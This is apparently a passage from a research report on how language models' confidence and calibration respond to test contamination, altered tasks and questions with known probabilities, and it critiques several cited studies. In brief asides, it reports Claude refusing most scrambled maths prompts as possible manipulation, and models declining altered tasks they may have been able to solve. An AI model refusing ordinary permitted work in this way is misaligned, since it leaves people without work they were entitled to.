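The best way to measure the effect of contamination is to add test material to the training data deliberately. Jiang and colleagues did this in an early experiment, training small GPT-2 models from scratch with and without the test material. Adding the test passages and questions raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, from 9.1 to 9.8 out of 100, and adding the answers as well raised it to 11.5. On MMLU the score rose only from 22.9% to 23.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so these models were probably too weak to benefit.

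On three of the four benchmarks, repeating the leaked test material raised scores at first, but they began to fall at around 10 repetitions and by 20 were sometimes lower than with no leak.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used much larger models from a suite called Hubble. These come in pairs with 8 billion parameters each, trained in the same way on 500 billion tokens, except that the data for one of them also contain test questions, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. The other model shows how well the first would have done without the leak. The researchers built many tests of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked, and measured how far the score was from the uncontaminated model's. The typical error, in percentage points, was:

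| Benchmark | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 11.6 | 24.0 |

With one copy of each leaked question, the error on MMLU was only 1.8 points. Since 30% of the questions leaked, the score could rise by at most 30 points. The 24-point rise on PopQA therefore means that heavy repetition turned roughly four-fifths of the leaked questions from wrong to right, compared with under half on MMLU and about a sixth on WinoGrande.

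The effect of contamination depends on how the model would have answered without it. The error was 0.5 points when Wei and colleagues leaked only MMLU questions that were easy for the uncontaminated model, and 29.2 points when they leaked only hard ones. The second figure is close to the maximum, so the model must have memorized nearly all of those answers.

Light contamination is hard to detect. When an MMLU question had one copy in the training data, the best practical detection method ranked it above a clean question only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 64 or more copies, it did so every time. The leaks that go undetected also raise scores least.

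Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant a few test questions in the training data, a practice they call spiking. As few as ten planted questions are enough to work out how a detector's scores relate to the probability that a question leaked. Giving less weight to questions that probably leaked reduced the typical MMLU error from 13.1 to 6.4 points in the heavily contaminated tests. The error fell to 1.8 points when a second model was also used to predict which leaked questions the first would have got right without the leak.

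Discounting leaked questions works poorly if the leaked questions were the hard ones, because the remaining questions are too easy. In that case, discounting reduced the error only from 29.2 to 22.3 points. Comparing calibration on leaked and clean questions has the same weakness, since the two groups may differ in difficulty as well as exposure.

### Increasing the pressure to memorize

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied how strongly training pushes a model to memorize and then looked at calibration as well as accuracy. They trained several versions of each model with the loss

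(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss is the ordinary one computed at a temperature of 0.1. It makes the training signal stronger, especially for text that appears repeatedly. For each of five benchmarks the training data contained 50 test questions with their answers, repeated many times, while the other questions (about 950) stayed out. The results for the small GPT-2 model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were:

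| α | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.3 | 69.1% | 64.4% |
| 0.6 | 73.2% | 64.8% |

Accuracy on leaked questions rose with α for all six models on all five benchmarks, while accuracy on other questions hardly changed. Zhang and Emami report that the expected calibration error did not worsen. More memorization therefore doesn't necessarily worsen calibration.

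The experiment is weak evidence for anything more specific. With 50 leaked questions, the rise from 63.5% to 73.2% amounts to about five more correct answers. The paper also gives two different figures for the model's accuracy on unseen ARC-Easy questions at α = 0, 63.2% and 45.8%, so the trend is more trustworthy than the accuracy levels. In one check, the gap in predictability between unseen and seen text shrank by about 90% as α rose from 0 to 1. Zhang and Emami read this as a sign of stronger memorization, but memorizing the seen text should widen the gap.

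The sharpened loss also complicates any conclusion about calibration, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities are right at a temperature of 0.1. A model that learned to assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two answers at that temperature would assign them only about 0.53 and 0.47 at the usual temperature of 1. The loss could therefore reduce a model's ordinary confidence while making it memorize more. The models' outputs became more repetitive as α increased, which suggests that their confidence rose. Still, these opposing effects could offset each other and leave the calibration error stable.

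### Training on what the model already knows

A fine-tuning experiment in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) produced clear overconfidence. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B each training question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, several times and used its answers to sort the questions into "known" and "unknown". They then trained copies of the model on six mixtures of equal size, from all unknown to all known, and tested them on new questions from OpenBookQA and two other benchmarks.

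Calibration got worse on all three tests as the mixture included more known questions. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to harm it. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

When training used only known questions, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising, eventually averaging above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Training on only unknown questions raised accuracy and confidence together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. At step 600, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 77% after training on known questions.

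The loss argument from earlier in the report suggests why. The researchers chose the known questions because the model already answered them correctly, so its accuracy on the training set is close to 100% from the start. Training can then lower the loss only by raising the model's confidence towards 100% too. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss on that question from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. The model carries this confidence over to test questions, which it does not always answer correctly, so it is overconfident on them despite being calibrated on its training set.

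Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing extreme confidence only on questions the model already knew. In one version, the calibration error on OpenBookQA fell from 0.112 to 0.025, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Deleting known questions was less reliable, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on the harder ARC questions but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

Known questions are also easier than unknown ones, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of an easy training set. The test questions had not leaked, so the result concerns how training on familiar material affects confidence in other questions. This matters for developers who train a model on many benchmark-style questions that it can already answer.

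### How contamination can help or harm calibration

The two experiments are compatible, because the effect of a leak on calibration depends on whether accuracy rises along with confidence. Imagine a model that gives every answer on a new test a confidence of 0.8 and gets 60% right, so that its ECE is 0.20. Now let 30% of the questions leak:

| Effect on the leaked questions | Their confidence | Their accuracy | ECE on the whole test |
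|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The model remembers the answers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Only confidence rises | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.245 |

If the model remembers the answers, its calibration on the whole test improves, although nothing has changed on the other 70% of questions. Zhang and Emami's leaked questions resemble this case because accuracy on them rose. The last row resembles what happened when Wang and colleagues trained on known questions and confidence kept rising after accuracy levelled off.

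Measuring resolution as well does not solve the problem. In the second row, resolution rises from zero to 0.032 just because the model recognizes leaked questions. That is almost as high as Claude Opus's 0.034 on the Polymarket questions.

### How much a good score is worth

A good calibration score on a test that may have leaked is worth more the smaller the leak could have been. Suppose a fraction f of the questions leaked and the model is perfectly calibrated on those, because it remembers the answers. Then its calibration error on the remaining questions must satisfy

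ECE on clean questions ≥ measured ECE / (1 − f)

When a model has almost no calibration error on leaked questions, a measured error of 0.03 could mean an error of about 0.04 on clean questions if 30% of the test leaked, or 0.30 if 90% did. The error on clean questions can be even higher when leaked and clean answers fall in the same confidence bin. For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, its correct answers to leaked questions offset some of its overconfidence on the clean ones.

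A bad calibration score on a contaminated benchmark is easier to interpret than a good one, because leaked questions whose answers the model remembers can hide overconfidence but cannot create it. For example, if a model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 on a test where 30% of the questions leaked and it remembers their answers, its ECE on the remaining questions is at least 0.20. However, a leak that raises confidence without improving accuracy can create overconfidence.

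The Hubble models would allow a more direct test. Wei and colleagues used them to correct accuracy, but one could also compare the confidence of paired models on the same questions. Because difficulty would stay fixed, this would show how much of the calibration on leaked questions comes from the leak. For models without a paired model, the best substitute is to measure calibration on both the original and the reworded questions. If calibration is good only on the originals, the model's confidence depends on their wording. If it is equally good on both, memorized wording is an unlikely explanation, though the model could still be matching questions by meaning.

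## Altered versions of familiar tasks

A stricter test than rewording a question is to change the task itself, so that the usual answer is wrong.

### Same method, different answer

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which has no digit above 8. In base 9, the units column, 7 + 2, gives 0 and carries 1, and so does the next column, 2 + 6 + 1. The method is the same in both bases, except that one carries at 9 instead of 10. A model that has stored base-10 sums, or a procedure that works only in base 10, will tend to answer 89.

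Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared the usual and altered versions of 11 tasks in GPT-4 and three other models of the time. A model might fail an altered task just because it misunderstood the new rule, so they also asked an easier question about each rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step:

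| Task | Alteration | Usual version | Altered version | Check on the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
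| Completing a set in a card game | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Unusual key | 64% | 45% | 94% |

The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, so some of their ability carried over. In chess, though, GPT-4 scored 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Misunderstanding the altered tasks can't explain most of GPT-4's drop in performance, because it usually passed the comprehension check.

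Some of the altered tasks may be inherently harder. Wu and colleagues point out that a musician might recall a melody in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. But familiarity seems to matter too, because difficulty doesn't easily explain the differences between bases. GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16 and 60% in base 8, both of which programmers use, compared with 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9.

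Examples in the prompt closed much of the gap. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 48% with one worked example, 80% with four, and 88% with sixteen. Much of the original loss therefore occurred because GPT-4 did not reliably use a method it could carry out. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. They also found that models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the altered ones.

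### Is the altered task testing the right skill?

A drop in accuracy can be hard to interpret, as a dispute about letter puzzles shows. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy about as well as people. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, replied with puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, on which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse. They argued that the models' earlier success depended on how similar the puzzles were to the training data.

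In one such puzzle, the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t, and "q a h v" becomes "q a h m". The letter m comes two places after v in the full shuffled alphabet, so "k w b f" should become "k w b t". In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that these puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models find difficult. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the letters' positions. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of about 200 people. It did about as well with a new shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorized the published puzzles.

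The reply makes a good case that GPT-4 could find the rules. Its case that counting was the sole cause of the earlier failures is less convincing, because the two versions of GPT-4 had different prompts. The version without code had to give only an answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Still, in one kind of puzzle the version with code got nine out of ten wrong, and it had not used code to count the interval in any of those nine.

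Which skill failed matters less for confidence, because a model with general uncertainty should become less confident whether it has difficulty with the analogy or the counting.

### Newer models and altered mathematics

Later tests had mixed results, with large drops in accuracy mostly in smaller models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used problems whose rules contradict familiar facts to test models trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 75% to 41% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64% to 36% in one with 3 billion. The paper attributes these drops to the models reciting known facts instead of applying the new rule.

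Reasoning before answering seems to help. *CTE-Bench* (2026) has models predict how a program will behave after a change to its code. In a preliminary run of 24 scenarios where the effects of the change appeared only later, DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 54% on the affected steps without reasoning and 78% with it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed mathematics problems in *ReverseMath*. For example, the answer to "A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs are in six boxes?" is 72. The reversed problem is "Six boxes hold 72 eggs. How many eggs are in each box?" A model that recites the original answer would output 72 instead of 12.

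The 20 open models that Zhao and colleagues tested did not consistently do worse on the reversed problems. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters scored 97% on both versions of GSM8K, but its score fell from 57% to 38% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The largest Gemma 3 model's score rose from 16% to 44% on the 2025 AIME. One reason for such gains may be that the researchers kept a reversed problem only if Gemini 3 Flash could solve it, which would tend to remove the hardest ones.

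Models repeated the original answer on only 1.4% of the reversed GSM8K problems, 2.9% of those from the older MATH-500 set and 0.2% of those from AgentCoMa, one of the newest sets. Zhao and colleagues describe the higher rates on older sets as suggestive of memorization but not conclusive. In one case, a model derived the correct answer, −1, then changed it to the original answer, 20, on the grounds that a number of feet could not be negative. But some of the largest drops in accuracy were on AgentCoMa, where one Nemotron model fell from 71% to 44%. Recitation can explain very little of that loss, since models almost never repeated the original answers there.

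In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or writing every second line backwards, without changing the mathematics. The prompt included instructions for undoing the scrambling where they were needed. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53% for a Nemotron model with 7 billion. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because Claude refused most prompts that involved manipulating characters.

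These results are better evidence of how well a model reads scrambled text than of whether it memorized the answers. Scrambling a problem doesn't change its answer, so a model that unscrambles and recognizes the problem could still recite the answer. A model that fails may be able to solve the original problem but not read the scrambled version.

### What new proofs add

The strongest evidence that models can do more than recite comes from solving open problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification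 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI has also solved other long-standing problems. Memorized answers cannot explain these results, because the problems had no known solutions.

The proofs do not show how a model forms its confidence. A system can try thousands of approaches, misjudge the chances of nearly all of them, and still succeed if one works and a proof checker confirms it. Testing whether Claude was calibrated would require the probabilities of success it assigned to many attempts, including the failed ones.

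It would be useful to measure confidence in Wu and colleagues' experiment with worked examples, where the sums are always in base 9 but accuracy rises from 39% to 88% as the prompt includes more examples. If a model's confidence rose by about the same amount, it would be tracking how well the model could do the task. If confidence instead reflected a stored success rate for addition, it would stay near 98%.

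### Confidence when the familiar words are gone

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured confidence as well as accuracy on altered questions. They used CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that include the relevant probabilities. In one question, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of those who do, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou replaced the names of the variables with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. The numbers and the correct answer stayed the same, so the change should not have affected a model that worked from the numbers.

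Their main test used five models and 500 questions of each of three kinds. Accuracy barely changed on questions about what one would observe, and fell by 2.7 percentage points on questions about what would have happened otherwise. The largest drop was on questions about the effects of an action:

| Model | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with placeholders | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 64.8% | 58.6% | 6.2 |
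| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8% | 52.0% | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.4% | 51.2% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8% | 53.6% | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.0% | 55.4% | 8.6 |

The drop was larger for topics on which people have firm causal beliefs, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. For questions about water, accuracy rose by 9 points. These differences suggest that the models were partly relying on associations with the words. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.2.

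Yu and Zhou also found almost no drop in accuracy on CLadder questions that already used nonsense words as names. They take this to confirm that familiar words cause the effect. But the models that gave varied answers to these questions scored near chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The drops were much larger on two sets of common-sense questions. In the larger models, accuracy fell from 92% to 62% on one set and from 81% to 63% on the other. These drops are harder to interpret because the researchers replaced every noun, which can remove information that the answer depends on. A reader can guess what happens when a glass falls on a stone floor, but not when an X₁ falls on an X₂.

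For CLadder, Yu and Zhou defined confidence as the higher of the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", scaled so that the two add up to 1. They then compared the questions a model answered correctly both times with a second group, which it answered correctly with names but wrongly with placeholders. In all five models, confidence on questions about actions fell two to five times as much in the second group. The difference was largest in Qwen2.5-14B, whose confidence fell by 0.135 on answers that became wrong and 0.025 on those that stayed right.

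This is what we would expect from a model that becomes less sure when it understands a question less well. Yu and Zhou argue, incorrectly, that random disruption would have lowered confidence equally in both groups. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, and the placeholders change this at random to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. At 0.4, the model switches to the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.6, a drop of 0.1. In the other three cases it stays right, and its average confidence rises by 0.1, to 0.8. Choosing the answers that switched selects cases in which the probability of the right answer fell sharply, and this selection alone can produce a larger drop in confidence.

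Even if the drop reflects real uncertainty, it may have been too small to preserve calibration. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by 8.6 points, so its average confidence needed to fall by 0.086 to keep the gap between them the same. Suppose that 8.6% of its answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. The questions it originally answered correctly then lowered its average confidence by

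0.554 × 0.025 + 0.086 × 0.135 ≈ 0.025

Confidence on the other 36% of questions would have had to fall by about 0.17 per question to make up the rest, more than it fell on the answers that became wrong. If some answers also changed from wrong to right, the required fall would be smaller. Yu and Zhou report neither ECE nor a Brier score, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

Their examples also cast doubt on the original confidence. In the three cases where Qwen2.5-14B's confidence dropped most, its confidence was at least 98.8% in the right answer with the names in place, and about 53–55% in the wrong answer without them. The numbers that determine the answer had not changed, so the near-certainty must have depended on the words. However, some of the altered questions were ungrammatical, such as "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?", which could reasonably make any reader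 less sure.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured ECE in small models that make quick decisions, before and after adding random typos to 20% of the characters. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of a model with 0.8 billion parameters fell by 10 points. Its ECE rose by 0.03, but the margin of error included no change. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have fallen by about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for accuracy.

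The same paper found that, across all model sizes, miscalibration on unaltered HANS questions was larger than the changes caused by typos. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that judges them by the words they share. Typos make a question look strange, so even a crude rule that lowers confidence on strange text will help. HANS questions look normal, but a cue that usually works gives the wrong answer, much as the usual answer to a familiar sum can be wrong in base 9.

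### Averaging over different wordings

Cox and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of wording on a model's confidence by sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question instead of repeating the same wording. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured uncertainty by how spread out these were.

They measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a lower uncertainty than a wrong one, but describe the result as better calibration. AUROC measures ranking, so it is closer to resolution than to calibration. If a model gave every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its AUROC would be 100%, even if half its answers were wrong, which would make it badly overconfident. The spread of the answers is also not a probability, so one can't compare it directly with accuracy.

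With 12 answers per question in both conditions, the AUROC was:

| Model | Questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | TriviaQA | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | Natural Questions | 68.1% | 73.1% |

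In a separate comparison with GPT-3.5, paraphrasing improved the ranking without reducing accuracy. The number of answers was the same with and without paraphrasing, so the gains came from varying the wording. The spread of answers to a single wording therefore partly reflects that wording in both GPT-3.5 and the Llama chat model.

The base model gained almost nothing. Cox and colleagues conclude that it responds well to the meaning of a question, and that post-training makes a model more sensitive to how the question is phrased. The second conclusion fits the earlier evidence that post-training disturbs calibration. But on TriviaQA, their own measure shows that both models were sensitive to wording, the base model only slightly less so. They calculate that, with two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings should account for about 17% of the spread if wording doesn't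 matter. The actual figures were 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model.

A model's stated confidence may depend more on how researchers ask for it than on how they ask the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.99 when researchers changed the prompt for the answer and 0.91 when they changed the prompt for the confidence.

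### When models decline the altered task

Kale (2026), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argues that memorization inflates models' confidence in their own abilities. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote 136 tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they rated as feasible for themselves, and confirmed this when prompted again. Kale then made three altered versions of each task, 408 per model, and asked the model to solve each one or declare it infeasible.

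| Model | Altered tasks declared infeasible |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% |

According to Kale, the models were wrongly confident that they could solve such problems in general because they had memorized solutions to the original tasks. This confidence disappeared when the alterations removed the familiar details.

The reversals are large, but the alterations changed much more than the tasks' familiarity. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced technical terms and changed how the items in a task were related. Google Translate then translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, while the data stayed in English. Finally, a program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. Any of these steps could make a task confusing or inconsistent. For instance, if three percentages add up to 100, they usually won't after each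 is changed separately. Kale had experts check the altered tasks and remove faulty ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't show that the remaining tasks were as clear as the originals.

The final prompt also differed from the earlier ones by inviting the model to call a task infeasible. Kale does not report testing the unaltered tasks with that prompt, so we can't tell how many of the reversals came from the alterations and how many from the prompt. The paper also reports the rate at which two versions of the same task get different verdicts. It gives 0.34 for Mistral Large on the science tasks, but by the paper's formula the rate must be at least 0.48, because the model declared 96% of the altered tasks infeasible after accepting all the originals.

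Even if the alterations caused every reversal, a model that declines an altered task is not overconfident about it. The simplest kind of lookup predictor would keep its old confidence and attempt the task, as in the base-9 example, but these models declined. They were right to decline any task they could not have solved, and underconfident about any they could have. Kale's measures count only the verdicts, so they do not distinguish these cases.

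The results would fit a model that becomes cautious whenever a task looks unusual, whether or not it is harder. But a refusal may not indicate low confidence. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude refused their scrambled problems because its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as a possible attempt to manipulate it.

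## Questions whose correct probability is known

An ordinary calibration score averages over many questions, because one right or wrong answer can't show whether a confidence of 0.7 was justified. But when a question is about a random draw, the correct probability follows from the question itself. If a bag holds three red marbles and one blue, the chance of drawing red is 0.75, and a model that gives 0.9 is off by 0.15 on that question.

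Matching the correct probabilities is harder than being calibrated. If half the bags in a test are 60% red and half are 80% red, a model that always gives red a 70% probability is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every bag.

Memorized probabilities are also little help here. A model may have memorized that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but its training text probably never gave the chance of drawing a red marble from 98 blue and 99 red ones, so only the method is familiar, as with counterfactual variants.

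### Marbles, trees and ranges of numbers

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested GPT-4o on exactly that bag and found that it gave "red" a probability of 99.7% as the next word. The correct probability is 99/197, or about 50.25%.

The study tested 12 models on three sets of questions. The largest set had 165,000 questions about picking one of two colours at random. Another had 33,600 word problems, such as whether lightning struck a spruce or a cedar in a grove with 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third had 4,500 questions about drawing a number from a range. For the range from 2 up to but not including 5, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 should each get a probability of one third.

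To measure the error they used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution has to move to become another. In their results it equals the straight-line distance between the correct probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

distance = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² )

For GPT-4o's marbles, both probabilities are off by 0.495, so the distance is 0.70. The averages for some post-trained models and some simple rules were:

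| Predictor | Colours | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: 70% on the more numerous option | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rule: random probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Rule: 100% on the more numerous option | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The 70% rule beat every model on both sets, although it depends only on which number is larger. The GPT models' word-problem scores look worse than they should because these models often gave much of their probability to words other than the two options.

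Irrelevant details had large effects. With 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, Mixtral gave purple a probability of 100%, when the correct figure is 34%. When the two colour names were swapped and nothing else changed, it gave white 10%. GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers when the prompt mentioned purple first, but tended to favour the more numerous colour when white came first. These preferences may come from associations in the training data, and they often outweighed the numbers in the question.

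### Base models and number frequency

Post-training made the probabilities more extreme. On the number ranges, the most likely number should have received 23% on average, but the open base models gave it 28% and their post-trained versions gave it 66%. The base models' distances were 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 after post-training. This comparison is imperfect because only the post-trained models were told to match the numbers in the text. The two groups can hardly be compared on the colour questions, because the base models put only 30–54% of their probability on the two colours.

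Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the models' errors were related to how common the numbers are. They counted how often each number appears in Dolma, the OLMo models' training text, and took the logarithm of the difference between the two counts. A larger difference was correlated with larger errors on the colour questions in base models (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71), but with smaller errors in the GPT models (−0.40 to −0.61).

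They interpret this as an effect of training-data frequency, but the size of the numbers could produce the same pattern. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so two numbers that differ greatly in frequency, such as 1 and 9, may also differ greatly in size. A model that splits its probability evenly makes its largest errors on such unequal numbers, while a model that puts nearly all of it on the larger number makes its smallest errors there. On the colour questions, base models were closer to splitting evenly, and GPT models were closer to favouring the larger number. Comparing pairs with the same ratio but different frequencies would separate the two explanations.

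### A belief about the draw or a choice of words

GPT-4o's 99.7% makes more sense as a choice of which colour to write than as a belief about the marbles, because someone who has to name one colour and wants to be right should always name the more likely one.

Wagner and Abend argue in *Express Your Doubts* (2025) that researchers often confuse these readings. They use the example of a coin that favours heads. A model that continues a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as such stories do, which may not be how often the coin lands that way. A model that has to predict the toss should write "heads" every time. Only a model that reports the chance of heads has a reason to give the coin's actual bias. They conclude that people who want the probability of an event should ask the model to state it, though they accept that current models often do this badly.

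In a side experiment by Lovering and colleagues, ten volunteers played a game in which they won a round if a simple program failed to guess whether they would choose heads or tails. They would have won half the rounds by choosing randomly, but they won 33%. Their choices were predictable, but that isn't evidence that they thought a coin was biased.

Newer models have the same difficulty with random choices. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models 1,024 times each to pick one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance. An attacker who knew the models' habits could have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time by attacking the least-inspected server, compared with 75% against a truly random inspector. In similar tasks, the models described the required distribution correctly in their written reasoning but then failed to follow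 it. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 separate draws from each of 15 distributions. Ten of the models failed on all 15. On a draw with a 70% chance of one outcome, seven models missed that figure by about 30 points, as they would if they nearly always gave the more likely outcome.

The second reading therefore explains many, but not all, extreme token probabilities without attributing a false belief to the model. A model naming the more likely colour would not have given purple a probability of 100% when there were almost twice as many white marbles as purple ones.

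### Guessing an age at death

Stated confidence avoids much of this ambiguity. Michael and colleagues used it in LifeEval, one of the six question sets in their study. A typical question specifies a person's sex and that they have lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

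P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. The researchers then calculated ECE with this probability in place of accuracy:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average correct probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
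| Correlation between the two probabilities | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups guessed ages almost equally well, but the reasoning models were better at judging how good their guesses were. The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%.

At the other extreme, the overconfidence of Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, rose by almost exactly one point for each point of difficulty, as happens when confidence stays the same however hard the question is. Aunt Bertha's table would show the same pattern if it stored a single figure for all questions about lifespans. The overconfidence of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose by only 0.05 points per point of difficulty, so a single stored figure can't explain its confidence.

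### The hard-easy effect

The 11 models were on average overconfident on hard LifeEval questions and underconfident on easy ones, as in the study's other question sets. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the correct probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the correct probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

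Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a forecaster judges the chance correctly half the time and otherwise falls back on 50%. When the correct probability is 10%, average confidence is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

When the correct probability is 90%, the forecaster's average confidence is 70%. The forecaster is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones, but has no general tendency to be too sure.

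Noise of this kind can't fully explain the errors in LifeEval, because the models were 24.6 points too confident at the narrowest margin but only 11.5 points too cautious at the widest. The chat models were also overconfident on average, which symmetrical noise around the right level would not cause.

The effect also fits both hypotheses about the source of confidence. A forecaster who can't tell how hard a question is should stay close to the average, and a partial lookup predictor that mixes a stored figure with some information about the question would do the same. But each LifeEval question gives the margin, so a model has little reason to be unsure which questions are hard.

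### Did the models remember the life tables?

The life tables are public, so the models may have trained on them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in 8,261 responses and look for signs of specific values from the tables. It found none in 4,188 of them, and those responses still showed both the overconfidence and the hard-easy effect.

The check is less informative about the good results. It found strong signs of the tables in 71% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 72% of those from DeepSeek-R1, two of the best-calibrated models. Only 35 and 45 of their responses, respectively, showed no signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better case because it had 692 responses with no signs, and their ECE was 0.037. Even so, a model can use a figure without writing it down.

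A model that had memorized the tables still couldn't simply recall its confidence. The tables list the chance of dying at each age, not the chance that a 25-year-old man will die within ten years of a guessed age of 79. To get that, the model has to combine the rates for 21 ages or find a good approximation.

### Updating on evidence

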